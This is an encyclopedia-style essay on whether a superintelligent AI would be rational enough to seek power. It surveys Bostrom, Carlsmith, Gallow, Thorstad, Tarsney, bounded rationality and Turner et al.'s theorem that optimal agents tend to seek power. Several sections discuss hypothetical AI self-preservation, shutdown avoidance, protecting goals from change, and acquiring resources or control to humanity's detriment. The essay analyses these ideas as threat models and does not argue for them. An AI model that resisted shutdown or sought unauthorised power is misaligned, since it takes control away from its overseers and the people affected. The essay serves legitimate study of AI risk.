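# Rationality and power-seeking in superintelligent agents

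## The question and the ideas behind it

In discussions of artificial intelligence, power-seeking means an AI system's efforts to gain or keep power. It is central to many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. According to these arguments, a very capable system would try to acquire resources and influence, whatever its designers built it for, because these help with almost any task. Humanity could lose control of its future as a result. The arguments usually assume that the system is rational enough to see that power would help and to act on that. It is unsettled how much rationality this takes and whether a superintelligent system would have that much.

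Suppose someone sends an AI agent to fetch a quart of milk. The agent can go to the shop, pay and come back. It could also first collect extra money in case the price has gone up, start several copies of itself in case one breaks down, or take control of the shop so that nobody can refuse to sell. In some circumstances each of these steps would make the milk more likely to arrive, though the person asked for none of them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent whose only goal is to deliver the milk as soon as possible. For that agent the extra steps would be a mistake, because they delay the delivery. If the goal were instead that the household never run out of milk again, taking control of the shop could be worthwhile, but the agent would do it only if it thought of that option.

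In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) compares creating agents much more intelligent than humans to playing with fire, because such agents would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans if their objectives were faulty. His argument has six steps, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* as claims about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with suitable goals will be much harder to build than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some agents with bad goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of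 humanity's prospects. The agent's rationality matters most in the fourth step, which claims that bad goals will lead some agents to seek power.

### Power, goals and superintelligence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) describes the artificial agents that worry researchers. Very roughly, they are systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. He adds that a language model is not particularly agentic by itself, but can become part of an agentic system when a user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and other software carries out the plan and feeds back the results. This description of an agent already includes a good deal of rationality, because a system that regularly failed to do what it believed would serve its goals would fit it badly.

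A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, the way most people want money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including odd ones such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't infer what a system ultimately wants from the fact that it is very intelligent, but we might still be able to guess which instrumental goals it would have.

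Power is the usual candidate for a means that is useful to almost any agent. It is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, through resources, options or influence over others. Tarsney observes that most of the other proposed means fit under this heading, since an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and information or better reasoning gives an existing agent more power. Whether power is useful to everyone depends on how it is defined. If it just means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively and without drawbacks, then more of it is useful to everyone by definition, and Gallow replies that the same is true of birthday candles, provided they have no drawbacks. Power in that sense is also relative to the agent's ends, so one agent can gain power without anyone else losing any. If power means having more options to choose from, the claim that it is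 useful is no longer true by definition and could be false. More options take longer to think through, and other people may resent whoever has them. The ability to bring about many different outcomes is closer to this second meaning, because an agent can have that ability without having any use for it.

Power-seeking is any action to gain or keep power, whatever the motive. Much of it is harmless. The dangerous cases are those in which an AI system seeks unauthorised power over humans. A system might value power for its own sake, or people might hand it power, but most of the literature and the question about rationality concern power as a means to other goals.

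Some authors define misalignment as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and others as unintended behaviour caused by a fault in a system's objectives. Thorstad compares these definitions and notes that an AI would meet them if it placed even slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. An argument for catastrophe requires far more severe misalignment. For example, the agent might give much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other achievement so highly that it outweighs that harm.

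A superintelligent agent is one that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all important tasks. This definition covers the agent's results but not how it achieves them. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That is very close to what philosophers call means-end rationality, which is taking the means that one believes will best serve one's goals. A system that scores highly on task performance would not obviously score highly on intelligence in Bostrom's sense, or vice versa.

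### Two claims in one thesis

The idea that very different AI systems would pursue the same means goes back to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. He argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but thought the word "drive" was misleading, since people have excellent reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

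Bostrom's own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that attaining several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five such things. An agent that continues to exist can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to protect its final goals, because if somebody rewrites them it will work towards something else. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily or is surrounded by rivals of similar strength.

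Gallow distinguishes two claims about Sia, a superintelligent agent about whose desires nobody knows anything. The Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis is the claim that it would probably be useful to Sia to have power, technology, resources and so on. The Instrumental Convergence Thesis is the claim that it will probably be rational for Sia to pursue them. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from the first claim to the second. The first does not imply the second, and Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. To know whether someone will pursue a thing, one has to know how good it would be to have, what they would have to give up to pursue it, how likely they are to succeed and what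 else they could be doing.

Gallow points out that any argument for catastrophe depends on the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, because such an argument has to establish how Sia is likely to behave. His version of the thesis is about what would be rational for her. He predicts what she will do by supposing that she is ideally rational and so always takes the best means available. In most discussions, the thesis is itself a prediction that superintelligent agents will pursue power and the other common means. In that form, it is true only if Sia is ideally rational, or close to it.

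Thorstad makes a similar distinction between two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He illustrates the difference with bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Some power-seeking, such as wanting to be paid every month, is harmless. Thorstad's third and much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

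### What rationality has to supply

Someone who doesn't try to become a billionaire or rob a bank isn't being irrational. Money would help them, but they don't pursue it in these ways because doing so would require too much sacrifice or because they care about other things. People can also fail to get something useful because they are bad at pursuing what they want, and this possibility matters for AI systems whose rationality is uncertain.

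In the milk example, suppose the agent wants the household never to run out, and taking control of the shop really is the best way to ensure this, even after every downside is counted and with no competing values. Before it acts, the agent has to believe that it could get control of a shop. It then has to connect this belief with the milk, which may be harder than it sounds if all its experience is of buying and carrying. Its goal must stay the same long enough for it to finish the plan. Finally, having concluded that taking the shop is the best means, it must act on that conclusion. If any of these steps fails, the agent won't take over the shop. Control of the shop would still have been just as useful to its goal, so the first half of Bostrom's sentence would be true of this agent and the second half false.

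Bostrom answers that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on agents whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds that of any human. Given what he means by intelligence, this is hard to dispute, since an agent with superb skill at matching means to ends will presumably find the useful means. But if superintelligence means outstanding performance, his answer applies only if such performance brings that skill with it in every area, including plans that concern the agent's own power. Bostrom himself notes in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". An example would be a system that designed better drugs and wrote better software than anyone alive, but never made plans about its own position in the world.

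One of his footnotes shows how much can depend on the assumption of rationality. Imagine an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. If it always chooses the action with the highest expected value by its own estimate, then even after making them it may use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. It may then check again, and go on acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Each check is worth less than the one before but still worth something. The conclusion depends on the agent taking any improvement, however slight, and most people would not consider someone unintelligent for stopping after counting the paperclips twice.

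### The conjecture

One conjecture in the debate about AI risk is that power-seeking requires an unusually high degree of rationality, which a superintelligent agent might not have. Such an agent could outperform every human at many things because it had accumulated excellent habits and rules of thumb, yet still fail to seek power in situations those habits did not cover. If the conjecture is right, catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI is less likely than it looks, even for systems with bad goals.

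Tarsney starts from nearly the opposite assumption. He writes that if we can predict that an agent will be "minimally" rational in its choice of means, we can already say something substantial about its instrumental goals without knowing anything about its final ones. But his formal model assumes much more than this. Its agents maximise expected utility in every decision they could face, meaning that they weight how much they want each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he is sceptical of the best-known argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. His results therefore leave the conjecture open, because they concern agents that maximise expected utility and the conjecture says that a superintelligent agent might not.

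Human beings offer some evidence that an agent need not be very rational to seek power, at least in modest amounts. Nobody is ideally rational, yet people often seek money, promotion and public office. The evidence is less clear for larger amounts of power. Very few people try to gain control over everyone else, but Thorstad attributes this partly to most people finding world domination unappealing. If so, few people try because of what they want as well as their chances of success, and the rarity of such attempts does not show that only an exceptionally rational agent would make one.

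The conjecture combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is how much rationality power-seeking requires. The answer may well depend on the kind of power, since acquiring a little extra money takes less foresight than displacing a government. The second is how rational a superintelligent agent would be, which depends on the systems people actually build and train and cannot be settled by definitions alone. The conjecture is reassuring only if power-seeking requires a high degree of rationality and superintelligent agents fall short of it. If the requirement is low, a superintelligent agent could be thoroughly inconsistent and still seek power. If the requirement is high but such agents come close to ideal rationality, they will meet it, and whether they seek power will depend on what they want and the drawbacks of seeking it.

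## What it means for an agent to be more or less rational

We need to know what makes one agent more rational than another before we can say how much rationality power-seeking requires. People call agents irrational for different kinds of failings. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit sort the standards of rationality into three kinds. Attitude-to-fact standards concern whether an agent's beliefs match the world. Attitude-to-attitude standards concern whether its beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together. Attitude-to-action standards concern whether it does what its beliefs and goals give it reason to do.

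Suppose an AI agent plans routes for a courier firm and wants as many parcels as possible to arrive on time. Access to the firm's purchasing account would help, because the agent could then hire extra vans. This is a modest kind of power, and the agent could fail to seek it in at least three ways:

- It doesn't know that the account exists, or wrongly believes that the firm has closed it.
- It wants conflicting things. When it considers late parcels it prefers having the account, and when it considers the paperwork it prefers not having it, so it applies for access and then gives it back.
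- It concludes that it should apply, but goes on rearranging routes as before.

An agent can also hold all the relevant beliefs but fail to connect them, like a milk-fetching agent that doesn't see that controlling the shop would help it get milk. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an ideal of perfect rationality in which people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves. He then relaxes this ideal to fit real people. How far an agent falls short of the ideal matters for power-seeking because power often helps only through several steps, and an agent that misses one of them won't see why power would help.

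### Plans

An agent that pursues anything over weeks or months also needs plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending to do something differs from wanting to do it. Someone on a diet can want cake and rationally not eat any. But if they intend to go to the dentist on Tuesday and don't go, without changing their mind, something has gone wrong.

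Bratman thinks three norms guide rational planning: consistency, coherence and stability (Stanford News, 2018). A plan is consistent if the agent could carry out all of it, assuming the agent's beliefs are true. Coherence requires the agent to fill in the means as time goes by. For example, a person who intends to have a cavity treated has to make an appointment at some point. Stability means keeping to a plan unless there is a reason to reconsider it. An agent without stability might begin many promising attempts to gain power and finish none.

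The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, contrasts these demands with a much weaker requirement. An agent violates it by being committed to a goal while refusing either to adopt a means that is clearly necessary for the goal or to give the goal up. This requirement alone would produce little power-seeking, because power is seldom strictly necessary. If the courier agent intends only to deliver 85 of the day's 100 parcels on time, and can do so with the vans it has, it can ignore the purchasing account without violating the requirement. The usual argument for expecting power-seeking needs an agent that chooses means because they are better than the alternatives, even when it could manage without them.

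### The decision-theoretic ideal

Decision theory makes "better than the alternatives" precise. It deals with prospects, which are lists of possible consequences and their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out several conditions that an ideally rational agent's preferences among prospects satisfy. The preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are also transitive, so if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.

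Two further conditions concern gambles. Continuity means that if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to it as Q, which rules out one thing being infinitely better than another. Independence means that if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a gamble between P and some third prospect to a gamble between Q and that same prospect at the same odds.

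John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) proved that if an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, we can assign a number u, its utility, to each consequence so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility:

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here the x's are the consequences and the p's their probabilities. For example, if utility equals money, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth 0. The theorem shows only that an agent with preferences of this kind will choose as if it had calculated these values, whether or not it actually does.

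We can use the same calculation for decisions about power. Suppose the courier agent can deliver 90 parcels on time without the purchasing account and 98 with it. If it applies for the account and the firm refuses, the time wasted reduces the number to 86. With an even chance of success, applying has an expected value of ½ × 98 + ½ × 86 = 92 parcels, so an ideally rational agent applies. With a 30% chance, the expected value is 89.6, which is less than 90, so it doesn't apply. An agent that follows the ideal exactly will apply whenever its chance is even slightly better than the break-even point of one in three, while a real agent might not bother, or might misjudge the chance.

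Not everyone accepts these conditions as requirements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle, since an agent might sensibly be unable to compare two very different things. It also discusses cases where choices that violate transitivity over time still serve a goal well. For example, an animal trying to gather food as fast as possible may learn from the options in front of it that a better one is about to appear, and its best choices can then look cyclical. So when a system departs from the ideal, we still have to ask whether the departure makes it worse at achieving its goals.

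### What a cycle of preferences can cost

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with cyclical preferences keeps paying and ends up where it started. Such preferences can come from a rule that looks reasonable. Suppose an agent is choosing between three contracts for server space and prefers whichever of two contracts is better on at least two of three features:

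| Contract | Speed | Reliability | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on speed and reliability. B beats C on speed and price. But C beats A on reliability and price, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Suppose the agent holds contract C and €100, and will pay €1 to exchange any contract for one it prefers. A dealer offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The agent accepts each time, so after three trades it has contract C again and €97. After 33 rounds of these trades, it has contract C and €1.

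The loss occurs only if somebody offers the right trades in the right order and the agent keeps accepting them. An agent that remembered the previous round, or looked three trades ahead, could refuse. An agent that changes its mind may also lose money, even if its preferences were consistent at every moment. Whether such losses would push advanced agents towards maximising expected utility is disputed.

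A cycle needn't stop an agent from seeking power either. The agent in the example has no stable ranking of the three contracts, but it may still prefer any of them to having no servers at all, and work hard to make sure that it has some. The inconsistency gets in the way only if it runs through the power itself, as it does for a courier agent that keeps applying for the account and giving it back. "Incoherent" can therefore describe both an agent that wastes a little of what it gains and one that never gains anything. (Researchers also use the word for random variation between a model's runs, which is a different matter again.)

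### Why there is no single scale

Suppose a deputy head teacher knows that as head she could do nearly everything she wants for her school. She thinks she would probably get the job and decides to apply, but she lets the deadline pass. Her beliefs are accurate, but she shows what philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A treasure hunter with a forged map has a different problem. He is consistent but ignorant, so he draws every correct conclusion from the map, raises the money, hires a crew and digs persistently in the wrong place. Neither gets what they want, and it is hard to see what it would mean to call one of them more rational overall.

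Theories of rationality have no common unit for measuring how rational an agent is. *Abstract Rationality*, a paper connecting rationality with logic, notes that they differ in what they assess (such as preferences, beliefs, intentions or strategies) and in what they require of it. Their standards can also conflict. Suppose the deputy head was wrong about the job, and the things she cares about gave her more reason to stay where she was. Then by missing the deadline she did what she had most reason to do, but she also failed to carry out an intention she had never reconsidered.

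If we measured rationality by simply counting failures, a thermostat would rank far above any human, but only because it has almost nothing to be wrong about. It has something like one belief, about the temperature of the room, and something like one goal, and it switches the heating on or off accordingly. If its sensor works, it is nearly faultless, because it has no second belief to contradict the first and no plan to abandon. A human has thousands of false or conflicting beliefs. List and Pettit observe that a richer set of attitudes exposes an agent to more ways of failing. A thermostat doesn't seek power because it cannot represent power, and making it more rational wouldn't change that.

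A chess engine has much more to keep track of, and it plays better than any human. It even seeks a sort of power within the game, winning a queen or restricting its opponent's moves when that helps. A faster processor would also help it win, but it never tries to get one. We could fault the courier agent for not knowing about the purchasing account, since it can form beliefs about accounts. The engine is highly capable and very consistent, but it represents only the game, so it cannot form beliefs about processors and isn't failing to act on any.

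The deputy head's representations are far more complex than the engine's. She can think about budgets, rivals and what she will want in ten years, which makes many more kinds of power available to her. She can also do a far wider range of tasks well, though she pursues what she wants less consistently.

According to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested, utility-maximising agent better than any individual human does. A firm can be an agent even if its members disagree about what it should do, as long as we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. The deputy head could work for such a firm without making it weak-willed, because somebody else would chase her for the form. Accounts, deadlines and audits can make an organisation more consistent than the people in it, and division of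 labour lets it do things that none of them could do alone. In principle, the same could be true of an AI system made of many unreliable parts.

These cases show the difference between three properties that the word "intelligent" tends to conflate. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. The complexity of its representations determines what it can have beliefs and goals about. Rationality concerns how well those beliefs and goals fit the world, each other and the system's actions. An agent that seeks power over people needs representations complex enough to include such power, or at least habits that lead to it, but a consistency score doesn't show whether an agent has either.

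All of this assumes that we know what the agent wants. Perhaps the deputy head never wanted to be head and let the deadline pass because she preferred a quiet life, in which case she behaved rationally. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals in artificial systems from their behaviour and their internal states. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If they are right, we may be able to describe an AI system that passes up a chance of power either as failing to pursue its goal or as having a different goal. We might still prefer whichever description better predicts what the system does next, though both can give the same predictions for a long time.

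### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Two agents can behave alike but work quite differently inside. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith imagines a mind with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The engine includes the system's model of the world and its ability to reason about how to achieve a goal. If training or an engineer put a new goal in the slot, the same engine would pursue it just as well. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In a messy case, the agent's pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and its goals are much harder to distinguish from its beliefs or skills.

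Carlsmith connects messiness with what some writers call "sphex-ish" behaviour, after a digger wasp known for its rigid routines. A sphex-ish system appears to pursue a goal, but small changes in its surroundings can make it stop doing anything useful. Systems at the other end of the spectrum adjust to new circumstances and keep promoting the goal. AlphaStar, an AI system trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in ways that reliably help it win, but Carlsmith considers it quite brittle in other respects.

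Carlsmith places humans somewhere between agents that reason explicitly and agents that act on local habits. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task and often do it decently on the first attempt, but may also reach into a cookie jar out of habit, having had no thought of cookies until they passed it. Habits can also work better than explicit reasoning. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail badly in cryptocurrency. Pressure to cope with many different environments favours explicit reasoning, but local habits are favoured when an agent must be quick in a narrow range of environments. Carlsmith therefore expects AI systems at around human level, and even somewhat above it, to remain messy to some extent, mixing the two.

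In a messy agent, goals and capabilities can also interfere with each other. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, and Fred loves doing that kind of work efficiently. They are equally clever and fit, but Bob will probably do the job worse, because the compassion that led him to apply will also distract him, however hard he tries. This wouldn't happen with clean minds, and we couldn't infer anything about why an agent was doing something from how well it did it.

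Messiness is different from irrationality. The bond trader may come closer to maximising expected returns than a colleague who calculates everything and is always too late. But if the market changes, she may keep following rules that no longer serve any of her goals. An agent like this can be close to ideal in some situations and hopeless in others. As Carlsmith notes, the usual arguments that AI systems will seek power require agents that reason about means and keep pursuing their goals competently in unfamiliar circumstances. If superintelligent agents turned out to be as dependent on local habits as the trader, those arguments would apply to them less well. Even so, he thinks messiness is "quite compatible with worries about alignment, power-seeking, etc", and gives humans as his evidence, though humans can also stop and reason when their habits fail. He admits that he isn't fully clear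 on the distinction, and he lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could have gone wrong.

### Doing the best with limited computation

The bond trader's habits make sense because thinking takes time, which the decision-theoretic ideal ignores. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed this problem in 1967, using the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires them to get the digit right, since it follows logically from what they already know, so they would have to compute it even if that cost more than the prize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists go further and think complete consistency is the wrong standard, because no human can check all of their beliefs for consistency.

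The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with an account of choice suited to the information and computing power that real organisms have. He called this bounded rationality. His main example was satisficing, in which an agent sets a level that would be good enough, searches until it finds an option that reaches it, and stops. A satisficer falls short of the ideal whenever a better option was available, but examining every option can take too long, as it would for someone who needs a home and tries to view every flat in the city before renting one.

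Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that Simon's work had produced no general account of how a limited agent should be designed. They also rejected the older approach in AI of writing programs that would find the right answer eventually. A chess program of that kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Their alternative compares whole programs. V is the average utility that an agent achieves across a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent behaves according to

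f_opt = the f that maximises V(f, E), out of all possible ways of behaving.

A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), out of all programs that can run on machine M.

In any interesting environment, no program achieves f_opt, because the agent would have to compute the best action before the situation changed. But there is always a best program that a given machine can run, even if nobody knows which one.

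A bounded-optimal agent can appear irrational. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that sorts mail and must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. It has three rules for choosing, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds. If the machine always uses the 0.7 rule, it finishes in time 30% of the time and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. With the 0.5 rule, it finishes in time half of the time and scores 0.25. The machine therefore does better with the 0.5 rule, but an observer who ignored the time limit would think it should use the 0.7 rule.

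Bounded optimality also depends on the machine and the environment, so "as rational as possible" doesn't pick out one way of behaving. Two bounded-optimal agents with the same goal could act very differently because one had a faster computer. An agent could also be bounded-optimal for the situations its designers had in mind and do badly elsewhere. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. So a program can do as well as its hardware allows without containing any goal that it could pursue more or less rationally. In this respect V resembles a measure of capability, and a high score doesn't establish that the program is a coherent agent.

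Limited computation could make an agent either more or less likely to seek power. Searching for ways to gain influence takes time, and if such searches are seldom worthwhile in the agent's environments, the best program for its hardware may never run them. But if extra resources nearly always help in those environments, the best program may include a habit of collecting them whenever they are available, since this takes little computation. The agent would then gather power without ever having worked out what it was for.

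## Whether a perfectly rational agent would seek power

An ideally rational agent with unlimited time to think is the easiest kind to reason about, though real systems will fall short of this ideal. If even that agent would often not seek power, then rationality isn't sufficient for power-seeking, and any argument for expecting catastrophe also needs a premise about what the agent wants.

### The informal argument

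The usual argument for expecting power-seeking has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the world, such as making diamonds or curing a disease.
2. For nearly all goals of this kind, more power would make success more likely.
3. Seeking power would do more for the goal than anything else the agent could do, even after subtracting the costs.
4. The agent recognises this and acts on it.

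If the agent's beliefs are accurate and the third premise is true, ideal rationality guarantees the fourth, but it does not help establish the first three.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, supports the second premise with a story about a distant planet. Travellers who found a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables there would guess that intelligent aliens had built it, even if they had no idea what it was for. Moving energy efficiently is useful for making diamonds and for making paperclips, so builders with very different purposes could use similar cables. The article calls a strategy convergent if it seems that at least 90% of possible goals would lead a capable agent to some version of it.

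The third premise is harder to establish. Suppose a traveller can buy a plane ticket to San Francisco for $20,000 from one seller or $400 from another. Buying the expensive ticket is better than staying at home, but nobody who knows about the cheap ticket should buy the expensive one. Seeking power could likewise be better than doing nothing but worse than some other means to the agent's goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. One natural account is that a means promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but we then have to specify the alternative we are comparing it with.

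The Arbital article argues that a perfectly rational agent would very probably acquire resources, since it is hard to imagine how an agent could make as many paperclips as possible without acquiring any. It allows an exception for agents that can fully satisfy their goals with limited effort and also prefer to have less impact on the world.

The article also claims that convergence becomes stronger as agents get more efficient at achieving their goals. Two very strong chess engines will probably solve a problem in the same way, while two weak ones may each find their own odd answer. That seems right when both engines have the goal of checkmate. But suppose one engine is trying to win and another is trying to lose. As beginners they might both move almost at random, and as they improved they would play more and more differently. Greater rationality makes agents with different goals behave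 more alike only where the same means is best for all of them, and elsewhere it makes them behave more differently.

An ideally rational agent that wanted power only as a means would give it up whenever doing so served its goal better. Similarly, a good chess program often protects its pawns but will sacrifice one when that makes checkmate more likely. An agent that collected resources merely out of habit might hold on to them even then.

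### Counting goals in a small world

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem about what optimal agents tend to do. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, which is a number for how much the agent values being there, and the rewards together represent its goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about the future, because a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its full value. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total of discounted reward. An agent with an optimal policy never makes a mistake, so it is as rational as an agent in this model can be. (Later results cover agents that choose less well.)

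Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never return. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state forever or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower inner state forever, but it must leave the upper one on the step after it arrives.

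Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

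Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, ½. In the lower state on the right, the agent can go to whichever inner state has the higher reward and stay there, so its power is the average of the larger of two draws, ⅔. In the lower state on the left, the agent can choose the better of its two states for the next step, but if it chooses the upper one, it must return on the step after. Its power there is between the other two values, at about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

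These numbers match the idea of power as the ability to bring about many different outcomes, but they depend on which goals we average over. If we were certain that the agent valued only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say what holds for "most" goals without deciding how likely each goal is. They take any assignment of rewards to states and rearrange the rewards in every possible way. They say one action tends to be better than another if, whatever rewards we start with, it is optimal in at least as many of the rearrangements as the other.

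We can do the count for a very patient agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. Only five states matter to it: shutdown and the two inner states of each room. There are 120 ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 among them. Going right is optimal in 60 of these, going left in 36 and shutting down in 30. (The figures add up to 126 because there are six ties.)

The pattern doesn't depend on these particular rewards. By relabelling states, we can match everything the agent could do in the left-hand room with something it could do in the right-hand room, but not the reverse, so the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one. Both contain a copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most goals. If the agent also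 has to choose between two regions that it can't reach in any other way, entering the larger one is at least as likely to be optimal for most goals. But an agent's options matter only if it cares about the future. If γ is 0, it looks only at the next state, and with independent rewards from the same distribution it is just as likely to go left as right.

This result holds for ideally rational agents, and it explains why so many goals would give them a reason to avoid being switched off. But the eight-state model contains no other agents, so the agent never gains an option at anyone's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but as Thorstad points out, they offer little argument for this. He adds that shutdown avoidance mostly helps to explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that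 was already trying to disempower humanity, not why an agent would try.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow asks what Sia, his superintelligent agent, would do if her desires were a random draw from all possible desires. Sia assigns a number to every way the whole world could turn out, and she maximises expected utility. Gallow puts three conditions on the draw: we expect no world to satisfy her better than any other, the numbers are distributed symmetrically around their average, and knowing her number for one world doesn't help us predict her number for another.

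Desires that don't support the usual instrumental goals are easy to find. The milk-fetching agent in a hurry has no reason to hoard resources, and an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself has no reason to survive. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it will make her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one will restore her original desire. She should press the left button even though doing so will change her goal.

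The instrumental convergence thesis allows for exceptions, so these cases don't refute it. Gallow's general results are a stronger challenge to it. In any one-off decision, randomly drawn desires are just as likely to make option A better than option B as the reverse. If Sia can care about her choices themselves as well as their results, each of n options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best. With three options, that chance is at least 25%. Sia might well use everyone's atoms for something else, but she might also prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi.

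When there are three or more options, they needn't all have the same chance of being best. Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a single outcome for certain and another is an even gamble between two outcomes. The value of the gamble is an average of two random numbers, which usually lies closer to the middle than one random number does. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best on the menu, and also more likely to be the worst. For normally distributed desires, Gallow shows that the spread in an option's value is proportional to

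√(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + … + P(Wₙ)²)

where the P's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for the certain option and about 0.71 for the even gamble. In his illustration with three options, the chances of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%, so the effect is modest. It doesn't favour power either. If Sia improved her own mind, she would probably leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

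In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, a and b, and changing her desires would ensure that she took a. If she keeps them, she can take whichever she likes better now. She is therefore comparing one outcome (changing her desires and getting a) with the better of two others (keeping them and getting a or b). If the values she places on these three outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

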